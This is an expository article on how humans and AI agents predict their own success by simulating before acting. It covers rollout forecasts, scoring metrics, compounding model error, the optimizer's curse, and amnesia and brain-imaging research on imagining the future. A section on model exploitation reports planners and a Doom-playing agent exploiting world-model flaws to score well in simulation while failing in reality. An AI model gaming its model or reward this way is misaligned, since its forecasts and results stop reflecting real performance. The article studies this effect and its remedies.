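# Predicting one's own success by simulating before acting, in humans and AI agents

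## What a simulated self-forecast consists of and how it is scored

A self-forecast is an agent's estimate, made before or during a task, of the probability that it will succeed. People make self-forecasts when they judge whether they can jump a ditch or meet a deadline. Engineers have begun to build them into robots and to ask language models for them. An agent can make a self-forecast by simulating the action, in imagination or in a learned model, and noting the outcome.

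*The influence of skill and task complexity on perception of nested affordances* (Seifert, Dicks and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 22 male climbers could predict the farthest hold they could manage. Each climber took a standard position on a slightly overhanging wall, with both hands on one hold, while an experimenter slid a second hold along a rail. The climber signalled when the second hold reached the farthest point he thought he could manage. He then climbed down, rested for a minute while the experimenter fixed the hold in place, and tried the move. The climbers made 352 attempts across four kinds of move, from touching the hold to using it to climb higher, and failed 96. Intermediate climbers failed 31.3% of their attempts and advanced climbers 23.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

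The climbers estimated their maximum reach well. Their best successful settings averaged 95% to 98% of the true maximum, and even their largest overestimates averaged no more than 5% beyond it. But more than a quarter of their attempts still failed, because at the edge of a climber's reach a few centimetres decide whether the climber succeeds or falls.

The experiment does not show how the climbers made their judgments. Seifert and colleagues work in ecological psychology, which holds that people directly perceive what their bodies can do in a given place, without mentally rehearsing it. But a climber might equally have imagined the move and noted whether the hand reached its target. It is easier to see what such a rehearsal involves in robots, because engineers have to build each part of it.

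### The parts of a simulated forecast

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) sets out the basic procedure. The robot observes its real surroundings once, then simulates the task using a world model, which predicts the state that will follow a given action. The robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the policy picks again from there. This repeats until the task ends or time runs out. One such run is called a rollout. The robot produces many rollouts from the same starting point, and its self-forecast is the fraction that pass a test for success. If 80 of 100 simulated flights reach the target within ten minutes, the aircraft's self-forecast is 0.8.

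The rollouts end differently because the world model samples each next state from a range of possible ones. A model that predicts only the most likely next state can produce a yes or a no, but not a probability. Counting successes also introduces sampling error. If the true share of successes in the model is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04 with a hundred rollouts and about 0.13 with ten. More rollouts reduce that error but don't correct a flawed world model, and small mistakes tend to grow during a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one.

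*World Models* (2026), a survey, counts a system as a world model only if its predictions depend on the action, it can run on its own output for many steps, and its predictions serve some decision. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) accordingly leaves out systems that merely generate plausible video. Video that is plausible but wrong can make a self-forecast too high. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper that misses an object while the generated video shows the object rising with it, so the rollout counts as a success.

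A rollout also needs a model of the actor. A robot has an advantage over any person here because it can run its actual policy, the program that will control the arm. But the actor also includes a body, and many policies read the positions of the robot's joints as well as the camera images. The world model that Wang and colleagues built therefore predicts both after each action and returns them to the policy. A cruder method assumes that the arm carried out the last command exactly and feeds that command back to the policy.

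Checking whether a simulated attempt succeeded can be trivial or laborious. In a grid world, a program can check whether the robot has arrived, but with generated video, a person or a model has to judge the outcome. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 20 to 30 generated segments into each full episode and had three people score each episode independently. Their protocol also allows a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to do the scoring. A scoring mistake carries over into the forecast, however good the rollouts were.

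An agent can also repeat the forecast during the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, programmed a simulated delivery robot to cross a grid of craters and dust zones to one of three goals. The robot ran rollouts for each goal and headed for the one with the highest confidence. On the way, it compared the obstacles in view with those its rollouts had predicted. If the rollouts had given a total probability of less than 5% to observations more surprising than what it saw, it ran new ones from its current position.

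The researchers then moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the robot's map. Across 100 attempts, the robot that could forecast again made significantly more deliveries than one that forecast only at the start. Re-forecasting brought no benefit when the map stayed correct. The world model was a copy of the test environment that lacked only the unknown obstacles, so the result applies to a stale map and provides little evidence about models that a robot has to learn.

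### Imagined versions of oneself

People cannot run a copy of their own policy. The nearest human equivalent is episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event in one's own future, including where it happens, who is there and how it unfolds. Cristina Atance and Daniela O'Neill introduced the term in *Episodic future thinking* (2001). In *Episodic Future Thinking* (2017), Schacter, Benoit and Szpunar distinguish simulating an event from predicting how likely an outcome is, and both of these from setting a goal and planning the steps towards it. They note that research on episodic future thinking almost always concerns simulation. Much of it therefore explains how people construct an imagined scene, but not whether the scene leads them to the right probability. Someone who pictures tomorrow's job interview once has only one rollout, so their estimated success rate from it can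 only be 0 or 1.

A self-forecast simulates an imagined version of oneself, which may differ from the real one. *Perceiving What Is Reachable Depends on Motor Representations* reviews reaching experiments in which people slightly overestimate the length of their arm. The error shrinks when they may also use their torso. The usual explanation is that people judge as if they could lean forward, as they do in daily life, while the experiment holds the trunk still. People can also simulate someone else's actions. *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances* describes work by Ramenzoni and colleagues, who asked observers how high they themselves or a person of a different size could reach. Both judgements were close to the true value.

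The rollout can also leave out part of the action. In *Reaction time-related compression underlies overestimation of time-constrained reachability* (Tani, Okuuchi and colleagues, 2026), 14 people reached for a target on a touch screen as quickly and accurately as they could. They took 0.63 seconds on average to reach a near target, and 0.88 seconds when they imagined the reach and marked its start and end on a keypad. In another task, the target appeared only briefly, and they judged whether they could have reached it in that time. When it appeared for 0.32 seconds, about half as long as they actually needed, they answered "possible" half the time.

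A further experiment with 26 people separated reaction time from movement time. The judgements left out about 82% of the reaction time but only 15% of the movement time, as if the imagined arm were already moving when the clock started. Tani and colleagues acknowledge that a greater readiness to say "possible" may explain part of this, since there was no penalty for wrong answers. Even so, the same people erred in opposite directions when they imagined the reach deliberately and when they judged it at a glance, so it is risky to treat "simulation" in people as one process.

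One candidate for the rollout in the human brain is replay, in which cells of the hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation, fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through a known space or task. A sequence lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation*, and *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* reports that it runs about 20 times as fast as the animal moves. Researchers still dispute whether replay simulates upcoming choices or mainly stores and maintains memories, as *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes. Even replay of a path not yet taken would supply only the rollout, and a self-forecast also needs a test for success and a probability.

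### Forecasts made without simulating

Instead of running rollouts, a forecaster can use the base rate, which is the success rate on past tasks of the same kind. A climber who has made seven of the last ten similar moves can forecast 0.7. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a robot that computes its chance of completing a plan from the known success rates of the separate actions. For example, a plan with three independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time has a 0.73 chance of success. The robot can't compute this chance if one of the rates is missing, and the old rates may no longer hold in new surroundings. For such cases the paper proposes repeated mental simulation. The case for simulation is strongest on tasks without a record, because where a record exists, a simulated forecast has to be more accurate than the base rate to be worth the extra effort.

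Judging from surface cues is even quicker. A forecaster might give a bug report a high probability of success because it is short and has a clear error message. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts under conditions that favour this method. A language model received a software task and could read the code but not run or change it. It then estimated the probability that an agent built on the same model would complete the task. The researchers expected the estimate to rest on cues such as the complexity of the codebase. The model may give fluent reasons for its estimate, but the procedure does not require it to work through the actions the agent would take. Separate tests are needed to establish whether language models can simulate themselves at all.

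Engineers can add the missing parts from outside the agent. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a language agent in text-based household and science environments proposes several actions. A separate world model predicts the next observation for each action, and the system estimates the probability of eventual success from each predicted situation. This is a one-step rollout, with a learned estimate in place of the remaining steps.

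### Scoring the forecast

All these methods produce a number that can be scored with the same measures. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at four. Forecaster A gives every task a 0.4 chance of success. Forecaster B gives a 0.9 chance to each of the four tasks the agent succeeds at and 0.7 to each of the six it fails.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 0.40 | 0.78 |
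| Actual success rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.298 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event happens. A is calibrated because 40% of the tasks it rates at 0.4 succeed, but B is not, because none of the tasks it rates at 0.7 succeed. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean forecast exceeds the actual success rate, which for B is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, and B's partly do, since its forecasts are 0.1 too low on the successes and 0.7 too high on the failures. The expected calibration error avoids this by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the absolute gap between forecast and success rate in each group, weighted by the group's share of tasks. For B this gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46.

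Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1.0, while A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so B would still score 1.0 if it halved all of them.

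The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. A scores (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24. B's ranking is perfect, but its inflated forecasts give it a score of (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.298, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

B is more useful for choosing which of the ten tasks to attempt, while A is more useful for budgeting for how many will get done. B's fault is also easier to repair. Given enough past outcomes, Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into realistic ones. Such a curve can't help A, because A gives every task the same number. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex made after reviewing finished code, the expected calibration error fell from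 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaling added no information about which tasks would fail, and the AUROC of those forecasts was only 0.58.

"Accurate" can therefore mean that forecasts have the right level or that they have the right order, and the following sections report both where a study allows it, which many do not. Ma and colleagues, like others in robotics, correlate imagined success rates with real ones across policies, which measures whether the order is right but does not detect an overestimate that is the same for every policy. The climbers gave no probabilities. If setting the hold counts as a forecast of certain success, they were overconfident by 0.27, but every forecast is then the same, so their failures cannot show whether they could tell which attempts would succeed.

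## Mathematical reasons why simulated forecasts go wrong

Rollouts measure how often a policy succeeds in the world model, which can differ from how often it succeeds in the real world for three reasons. Small prediction errors can grow from step to step, the model's estimate of each step's reliability can be wrong, and an agent that compares several plans tends to pick one whose forecast is too high.

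### Errors that grow during a rollout

Take a world model that predicts a drone's position after each action and is never more than e = 0.01 metres off over a single step. The second prediction starts from the first predicted position, not from the real one. Its error therefore has two parts: a fresh error of up to 0.01 metres, and the old error, which the drone's dynamics may stretch or shrink by a factor L. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the rule for each step:

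new error ≤ e + L × old error

If the error starts at zero, it is at most e after one step, e + eL after two, and e + eL + eL² after three. After H steps it is at most e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), or H × e when L is exactly 1.

| Stretch factor L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m |

When L = 1.1, halving the one-step error also halves the upper bound on the error after 50 steps, but lengthening the rollout by about seven steps cancels the gain. Li and colleagues consider L above 1 normal in chaotic systems and in handling objects, where contact magnifies small differences. For example, a gripper that arrives a few millimetres to one side may knock a cup over instead of grasping it.

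The formula gives an upper bound on the error. Actual errors are often smaller, since errors can cancel and the formula ignores this, as *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out about a similar bound. But the bound holds only if e covers every state the rollout visits. Engineers usually measure e on recorded data, and errors can be larger once a rollout drifts into unfamiliar states.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested what drives this growth in practice. They built artificial systems with three state variables and varied how quickly a disturbance in each system died away. They trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, then fed each prediction back in to predict the next step. The error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones.

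Other factors mattered less. Random noise in the system raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made little difference as long as the system remained equally stable. Changing the network's size or the amount of training data had little effect on these systems, and no type of model was best on every simulated robot. On most tasks, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

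Newer world models show similar patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four of them and found exponential error growth in only one, MoSim, which predicts each state solely from the previous one. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. When Li and colleagues ran MoSim on a simulated walking humanoid, its mean squared error rose from 0.7 after one step to 9.3 after 16, but only to 20.4 after 200. Video models can fail sooner. In an example from *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026), a bowl dissolves into a blob within seconds once the model has to predict from frames it generated itself.

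### From wrong states to wrong probabilities

An error in the predicted state makes a self-forecast wrong only if it changes the result of the success test. A drone can land half a metre from its predicted position and still succeed if it has to land in a field, but not if it has to land on a charging plate. Bounding the error in the forecast of success requires starting from probabilities.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far errors in a model can throw off a forecast. Let d be the largest error the model makes, from any state, in the probability of any set of next states. The forecast probability of success after H steps is wrong by at most H × d. If a grip slips 3% of the time and the model uses 1%, d is at least 0.02.

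To see why, suppose the real attempt and the rollout run side by side with the same random draws. While they are in the same state, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most d, so the chance that they separate within H steps is at most H × d. If they don't separate, they either both succeed or both fail.

With d = 0.01, the bound on the forecast error is 0.5 after 50 steps and 2 after 200. A bound of 2 is uninformative, because a probability cannot be off by more than 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) fixes this with a bound based on how much the real and simulated distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap, so the forecast error after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − d)^H, which is 0.39 after 50 steps and 0.87 after 200.

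Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound on total reward cannot be improved. Their example can be adapted to a task with one outcome. If a robot never drops the cup it carries, but its world model gives it a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step, the forecast success rate over 50 steps is 0.61 and the true rate is 1. This error equals the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, since better analysis cannot shrink the gap.

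*World Models* describes errors as accumulating multiplicatively and also cites a bound that grows in proportion to the rollout's length. Both can be true because the two kinds of bound measure different errors: distances between states can multiply, while errors in probability at most add up. The simulation lemma can also fail to give a useful bound. If a deterministic model places the drone one centimetre from its true position, it gives the true position zero probability. Then d is 1 and the lemma allows any error, even if every forecast is right. The stretch factor is a better guide for such a model.

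### Misjudging the reliability of each step

A forecast can be badly wrong even if the model represents every state correctly. Suppose a task has 30 steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step works 97% of the time, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability 0.97^30, or about 40%. A model that estimates 99% for each step forecasts 0.99^30, or about 74%. Overestimating each step by 2 percentage points thus makes the forecast 34 points too high. The simulation lemma's upper bound on this error is 60 points (30 × 2).

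Experience corrects such an error slowly. If a step fails 3% of the time, an agent that tries it 100 times has about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one failure, in which case it could reasonably conclude that the step works 99% of the time. The robot described earlier, which multiplies the known success rates of its actions, faces the same problem, so the problem is not limited to simulation.

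More rollouts do not correct the model's error, because they only bring their average closer to the success rate in the model. With a hundred rollouts, the model's error already accounts for about 98% of the expected squared error in the forecast.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

Now suppose the agent considers ten plans instead of one, each of which would really succeed 60% of the time. It runs 24 rollouts of each in a perfect world model, which gives every forecast a standard error of 0.1. Some forecasts come out too high and others too low, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest. On average, that forecast will be about 0.75.

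Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated that when options have equal true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces this bias even though each forecast is unbiased on its own.

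*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen plan's forecast is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The agent chooses the plan with the highest forecast, so that forecast is at least as high as the truly best plan's. The chosen plan's true value is no higher than the best plan's. Its forecast therefore overestimates its true value by at least as much as the best plan's forecast does, and the best plan's forecast error averages zero.

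The effect shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because the best plan then usually gets the highest forecast. For three options spaced one standard error apart, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard errors. Smith and Winkler first reported the second figure as 0.22, then corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding a mistake in their simulation. The effect also shrinks when the forecasts share their errors. If a model overrates every plan by 0.1, choosing among the plans adds no further error.

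An agent can remove the part of the effect that comes from sampling by forecasting the chosen plan again with fresh rollouts. But a world model can also be wrong about each plan by a different amount, and new rollouts in the same model repeat those errors. A planner that searches for the highest forecast will then favour plans that the model overrates, which researchers call model exploitation. This can happen even if the model's errors average zero across all plans, so it does not require the general bias towards success that a model can learn from training data with few failures.

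Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this with released world models that predict compressed versions of camera images. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, the planner simulated 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, and sampled new ones around them. The researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round.

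Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the model predicted better and better results. With 60 rounds, success was 28%. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, so longer searches often do little harm.

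Among problems that the planner had already solved, the predicted distance to the goal barely separated later successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.51 on the two-room task and 0.55 on a task with a cube. A world model can therefore discriminate well among ordinary plans but poorly among the plans that a search selects.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case, in which an agent was trained to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. In early experiments, the agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs that had begun to form. With the model's randomness turned almost off, agents survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random actions achieved 210. Exploitation does not explain the whole gap, because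 at this setting the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so any policy would have survived longer in the model than in the real game.

Planners can also be too optimistic because they rely on a learned estimate of later rewards that is too high. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), planners overestimated their returns by about 2.1 when they looked 10 steps ahead and by about 2.5 at 30. Planners that follow gradients were nearly as optimistic as planners that sample at random, although one might expect them to find flaws more efficiently. The paper attributes the overestimates to the learned estimate of later rewards, which the training method is designed to set on the high side.

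### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to limit compounding error is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, train a policy on rollouts that start from states the agent has actually visited and stop after a few steps. Their first bound on the resulting error is smallest at a rollout length of zero, which would mean not using the model at all. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well the model's accuracy carried over to new policies.

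Short rollouts don't reach the end of a long task, so an agent forecasting its own success also needs a learned estimate of its chances from the point where the rollout stops, and that estimate can be wrong too. Before it starts, the agent has only one real state to simulate from. Once under way, it can forecast again from each new state, like the delivery robot that ran new rollouts when its surroundings didn't match its predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists periodically returning to observed evidence among the useful remedies, but finds that none of them eliminates compounding error.

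Another approach is to train the model on the horizon at which the agent will use it. Li and colleagues built a model that takes the starting state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the final state directly. On the humanoid, its error after 200 steps was 7.8, compared with 20.4 for MoSim. Retraining an older model on horizons of up to 100 steps gave most of the same benefit, but made its one-step predictions about two and a half times worse. Predicting the final state directly works best when the actions are known in advance, because a policy that reacts to what it sees needs the states in between. Errors in those states can make it choose different actions than it would in reality.

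Bardhan and colleagues kept the step-by-step rollout but trained their video model on its own imperfect output. The model continued a scene for up to nine clips and then generated 16 alternative continuations, which the training procedure scored against real footage. After training, its videos were closer to the real footage than the original model's in 98% of comparisons. The researchers measured how faithful the images were, so forecasts of success may not have improved as much.

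Ensembles address uncertainty about the model itself. An engineer trains several models on different samples of the data and compares their rollouts. If the five forecasts are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the engineer should trust their mean of 0.6 less than if all five were 0.6. Ensembles can take considerable computing time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes five models as too few for long rollouts and uses a hundred. Models that learn from the same data can also share a mistake. In the two-room task, the planner exploited position labels that did not match the images, and every model trained on those labels could learn the same error.

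A planner can also subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the five forecasts above would give a score of 0.37 instead of 0.6. This discourages plans that score well under only some of the models, but it also makes the planner pass over good plans in unfamiliar situations. The penalised score is no longer a calibrated probability, so an agent that reported it as its self-forecast would tend to be underconfident.

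A penalty must also apply where the model is wrong. Tian and colleagues found that the predicted end states of failing plans almost always looked as familiar as real images, so they used a different signal. A small network inferred from the predicted states which actions could have produced them, and they penalised plans whose actions did not match. In the two-room task this raised success from 39% to 76%, and across the tested models it added at most 3.1% to planning time.

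Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse by combining each estimate with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the true success rates of similar plans average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A forecast of 0.75 whose error also has a standard deviation of 0.1 should then move halfway toward that average, to 0.675. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior average and standard deviation. An agent can take them from its base rate only if it has a record of similar tasks.

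### Forecasts that are too low

Choosing the best-looking plan always pushes the forecast up on average. The other errors can go in either direction. For example, forecasts are too low when they leave out the actor's ability to correct mistakes, which is a common omission. If the actor in the 30-step task notices two out of three slips and corrects them in time, the reliability of each step rises from 97% to 99%, and the task succeeds 74% of the time. A rollout that treats every slip as permanent would forecast only 40%.

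A policy that steers back towards its path can also reduce compounding error. In the drone example, lowering the stretch factor from 1.1 to 0.9 reduces the ceiling on the error after 50 steps from 11.6 metres to 0.1 metres. A rollout shows this only if it includes the policy's reactions, so a rollout of a fixed list of actions will be too pessimistic about an agent that corrects itself as it acts. The benefit is limited if the agent uses the same flawed model to correct itself. In the cube task of Tian and colleagues, the standard planner succeeded 64% of the time when it carried out one plan to the end and 70% when it replanned along the way.

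Averaging can also make a forecast too low. Suppose half of all objects are easy to grip, with 99% reliability per step, and half are awkward, with 95%. The average is 97%, which gives a forecast of 40% success over 30 steps. The true rate is about 48%, the mean of 74% for easy objects and 21% for awkward ones, because the failures are concentrated on the awkward objects.

Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately reversed the bias by making the simulated game more random than the real one, so that the agent could not rely on the model's quirks. At one randomness setting, the agent survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, although individual runs varied by more than 500 steps. At a slightly lower setting, the forecast was still too high, at 1,145 steps in the model and 868 in the real game. The researchers had to test the agent in the real game to learn which settings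 made the forecast too high or too low.

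## Amnesia and brain imaging studies of imagining one's own future

Studies of amnesia and brain activity suggest that imagining one's future relies on episodic memory, the memory of specific events in one's past. An imagined attempt at a task is then likely to have the same gaps as those memories. An engineer can check what data a robot's world model learned from, but people can't inspect the sources of their own simulations in this way.

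### Two accounts of how the brain builds a future event

In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people imagine future events by recombining pieces of remembered ones, an idea they called the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. In *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future*, McLelland, Schacter and Addis (2015) explain that separate brain regions process the different features of an event, and that recalling the event means putting these pieces back together rather than replaying a recording. A system that works this way can also combine pieces of different events, so someone imagining a job interview could place a former manager in an office they saw last week. The same process sometimes combines pieces by mistake, which leads people to misremember what happened.

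The neuroscientists Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire instead emphasise the setting of a remembered or imagined event. In *Deconstructing episodic memory with construction* (2007), they pointed out that imagining a fictitious experience activates a similar brain network to recalling a real one, even when the fiction has no explicit link to oneself or a particular time. According to their scene construction theory, the hippocampus builds a coherent three-dimensional space that holds the people and objects in the event.

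McLelland and colleagues argue that both accounts may be right, since the brain could take details from memory and then combine them into a new scene. But a simulated attempt would go wrong differently under each account. A speaker who draws on unrepresentative memories may imagine the wrong kind of audience. If the details are combined badly, a climber may picture every hold correctly and still misjudge the distance between them.

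### Patients who cannot picture tomorrow

The first evidence came from single patients. In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving described K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could not recall any specific event from his life, although he kept his general knowledge. When K.C. tried to imagine what he might do in the future, he reported that his mind was blank. After a cardiac arrest, another patient, D.B., could give no details of his own past or future but still knew about past and possible future events in public life.

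*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) adds anecdotes about H.M., whose surgeons had removed much of his medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to treat epilepsy. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". K.C. and D.B. had widespread brain damage, and nobody formally tested H.M.'s imagination, so these cases could not show which brain region people need to imagine their future.

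Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) ran the first systematic test in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They compared five amnesic men, whose scans showed damage mainly to the hippocampus on both sides, with ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Each man described ten imagined scenes. Seven had ordinary settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three were possible events in his own future: something at Christmas, something next weekend and a meeting with a friend. A card on the desk reminded him of the topic.

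The researchers counted the details in each description and rated its quality. They also asked the men how present they felt in the scene, how vivid it was, and which statements from a list described it, such as "it was a collection of separate images". The richness index combines all these measures.

| Average score | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Richness index (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 45.06 |
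| Spatial details | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Own rating of presence (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 3.65 |
| Own rating of vividness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.88 |
| Own rating of difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.20 | 2.13 |

The patients produced poorer and more fragmented scenes than the controls but rated them almost as vivid as the controls rated theirs. With only five patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. The patients noticed the fragmentation when the statements drew their attention to it, so they had some insight into what was missing.

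The patients had as much trouble imagining everyday scenes as personal future events. This counts against a third theory, that the hippocampus lets people project themselves through time, because a beach scene need not be set at any particular time. A lack of ideas alone does not explain the deficit either. When the researchers gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells to work with, his scenes did not improve.

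The main scorer knew which participants were patients, but a second scorer who did not know gave similar scores to a small sample. Mullally and Maguire report the same deficit in another seven people with hippocampal damage. They also describe amnesic patients who had trouble imagining the future but could tell detailed stories about drawings, so a general problem with storytelling is an unlikely explanation.

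### The dispute over the hippocampus

In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events as well as healthy people did. Participants had three minutes to describe an event in response to a single cue word. Squire's team argued that many patients who had failed such tests also had damage outside the hippocampus. McLelland and colleagues describe evidence that such damage can matter, since patients with an intact hippocampus but lesions in the parietal or prefrontal cortex also imagined scenes in much less detail than controls.

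The argument is harder to apply to the five men in the 2007 study, because the hippocampus was the only damaged area they had in common. But Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that a scan cannot show whether healthy-looking tissue still works.

Mullally and Maguire reply that the patients in Squire's study were not amnesic, since their memory was only slightly worse than that of controls. Addis and Schacter suggest that patients who still remember their distant past can draw details from it to imagine the future. This explanation is incomplete, because some patients with intact distant memories still have difficulty imagining the future.

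The amount of surviving tissue may matter too. One of the five men, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) compared him with Jon, a patient with amnesia since early life. Each had lost half the volume of the hippocampus on both sides but could still imagine new scenes, and the remaining tissue was active during brain scans. People whose damage dates from childhood may also have learned to assemble a description from general knowledge without picturing anything.

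Results also depend on the test. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem reported in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* (2011) that H.C. performed normally when they gave her the outline of a scene. Another group had found that she performed well below normal when she had to invent an event from a cue word. In *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, patients did as well as controls on four imagery tasks but had trouble remembering the materials afterwards. The paper concludes that long-term memory needs the hippocampus but many forms of spatial imagery do not.

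Severe amnesia usually seems to come with impoverished imagination, but the hippocampus's exact role in this remains unsettled. Episodic memory alone is not enough for imagining the future. People with semantic dementia, who lose general knowledge, can describe past events in as much detail as healthy people but have difficulty imagining future ones. *Compromised future thinking* (2022) found poor future thinking in people with epilepsy in the right temporal lobe, although they could construct scenes normally.

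A patient who cannot mentally construct a scene may still be able to judge what is likely to happen. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with hippocampal damage two tasks that required reasoning about how events might have turned out differently. The patients worked out plausible alternatives about as well as controls, with only subtle differences. McLelland and colleagues cite similar evidence that amnesia disrupts constructing specific episodes more than considering future outcomes. These findings suggest that a person could sensibly predict their own success without picturing the attempt, though none of the tasks required patients to estimate a probability of success.

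### What brain imaging adds

Healthy people use many of the same brain regions to recall an event and to imagine one. *The Future of Memory* (Schacter, Addis and colleagues, 2012) lists the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, the posterior cingulate cortex, and parts of the frontal, parietal and lateral temporal lobes. These regions largely coincide with the default network, which researchers first noticed because it is more active during rest than during demanding tasks. People resting in a scanner probably spend much of that time remembering and imagining.

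Brain activity when people imagine the future only partly overlaps with activity when they remember the past. Addis, Wong and Schacter (2007) asked people to find a past or future event, press a button once they had one in mind, and then fill in the details. During the search, the right frontal pole and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex responded more to future events than to past ones. The left hippocampus was active for both, but the right hippocampus was active only for future events. These differences disappeared once people were filling in details. This fits the idea that a new event takes extra work to assemble.

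But the comparison mixes up time and imagination, because the past events were real and the future events were imagined. In a later experiment, Addis and colleagues also asked people to imagine events that might have happened in their past. Brain activity was nearly identical for imagined past and future events, and one set of regions in the default network was more active when people imagined events, whether past or future, than when they remembered real ones. Much of the activity that had seemed to come from thinking about the future was therefore due to imagining.

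Some brain regions may still be specifically involved in thinking about other times. In 2010 Nyberg and colleagues scanned people while they remembered a short walk, imagined taking it in the future, or imagined taking it at that moment. Parts of the left frontal and parietal cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus responded more to the past and future walks than to the present one. The medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, did not. This again suggests that the hippocampus is not specialised for imagining the future. The conclusion depends on whether people imagined the present walk without thinking about other times.

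Shared activity does not prove that the brain performs the same computation when remembering and imagining, since one region can have several functions. The patient studies strengthen the case for a link, because damage that harms memory often harms imagination too. Studies of healthy ageing also support the link, as older adults give fewer episodic details than younger ones about both past and future events, and those who recall fewer details also tend to imagine fewer.

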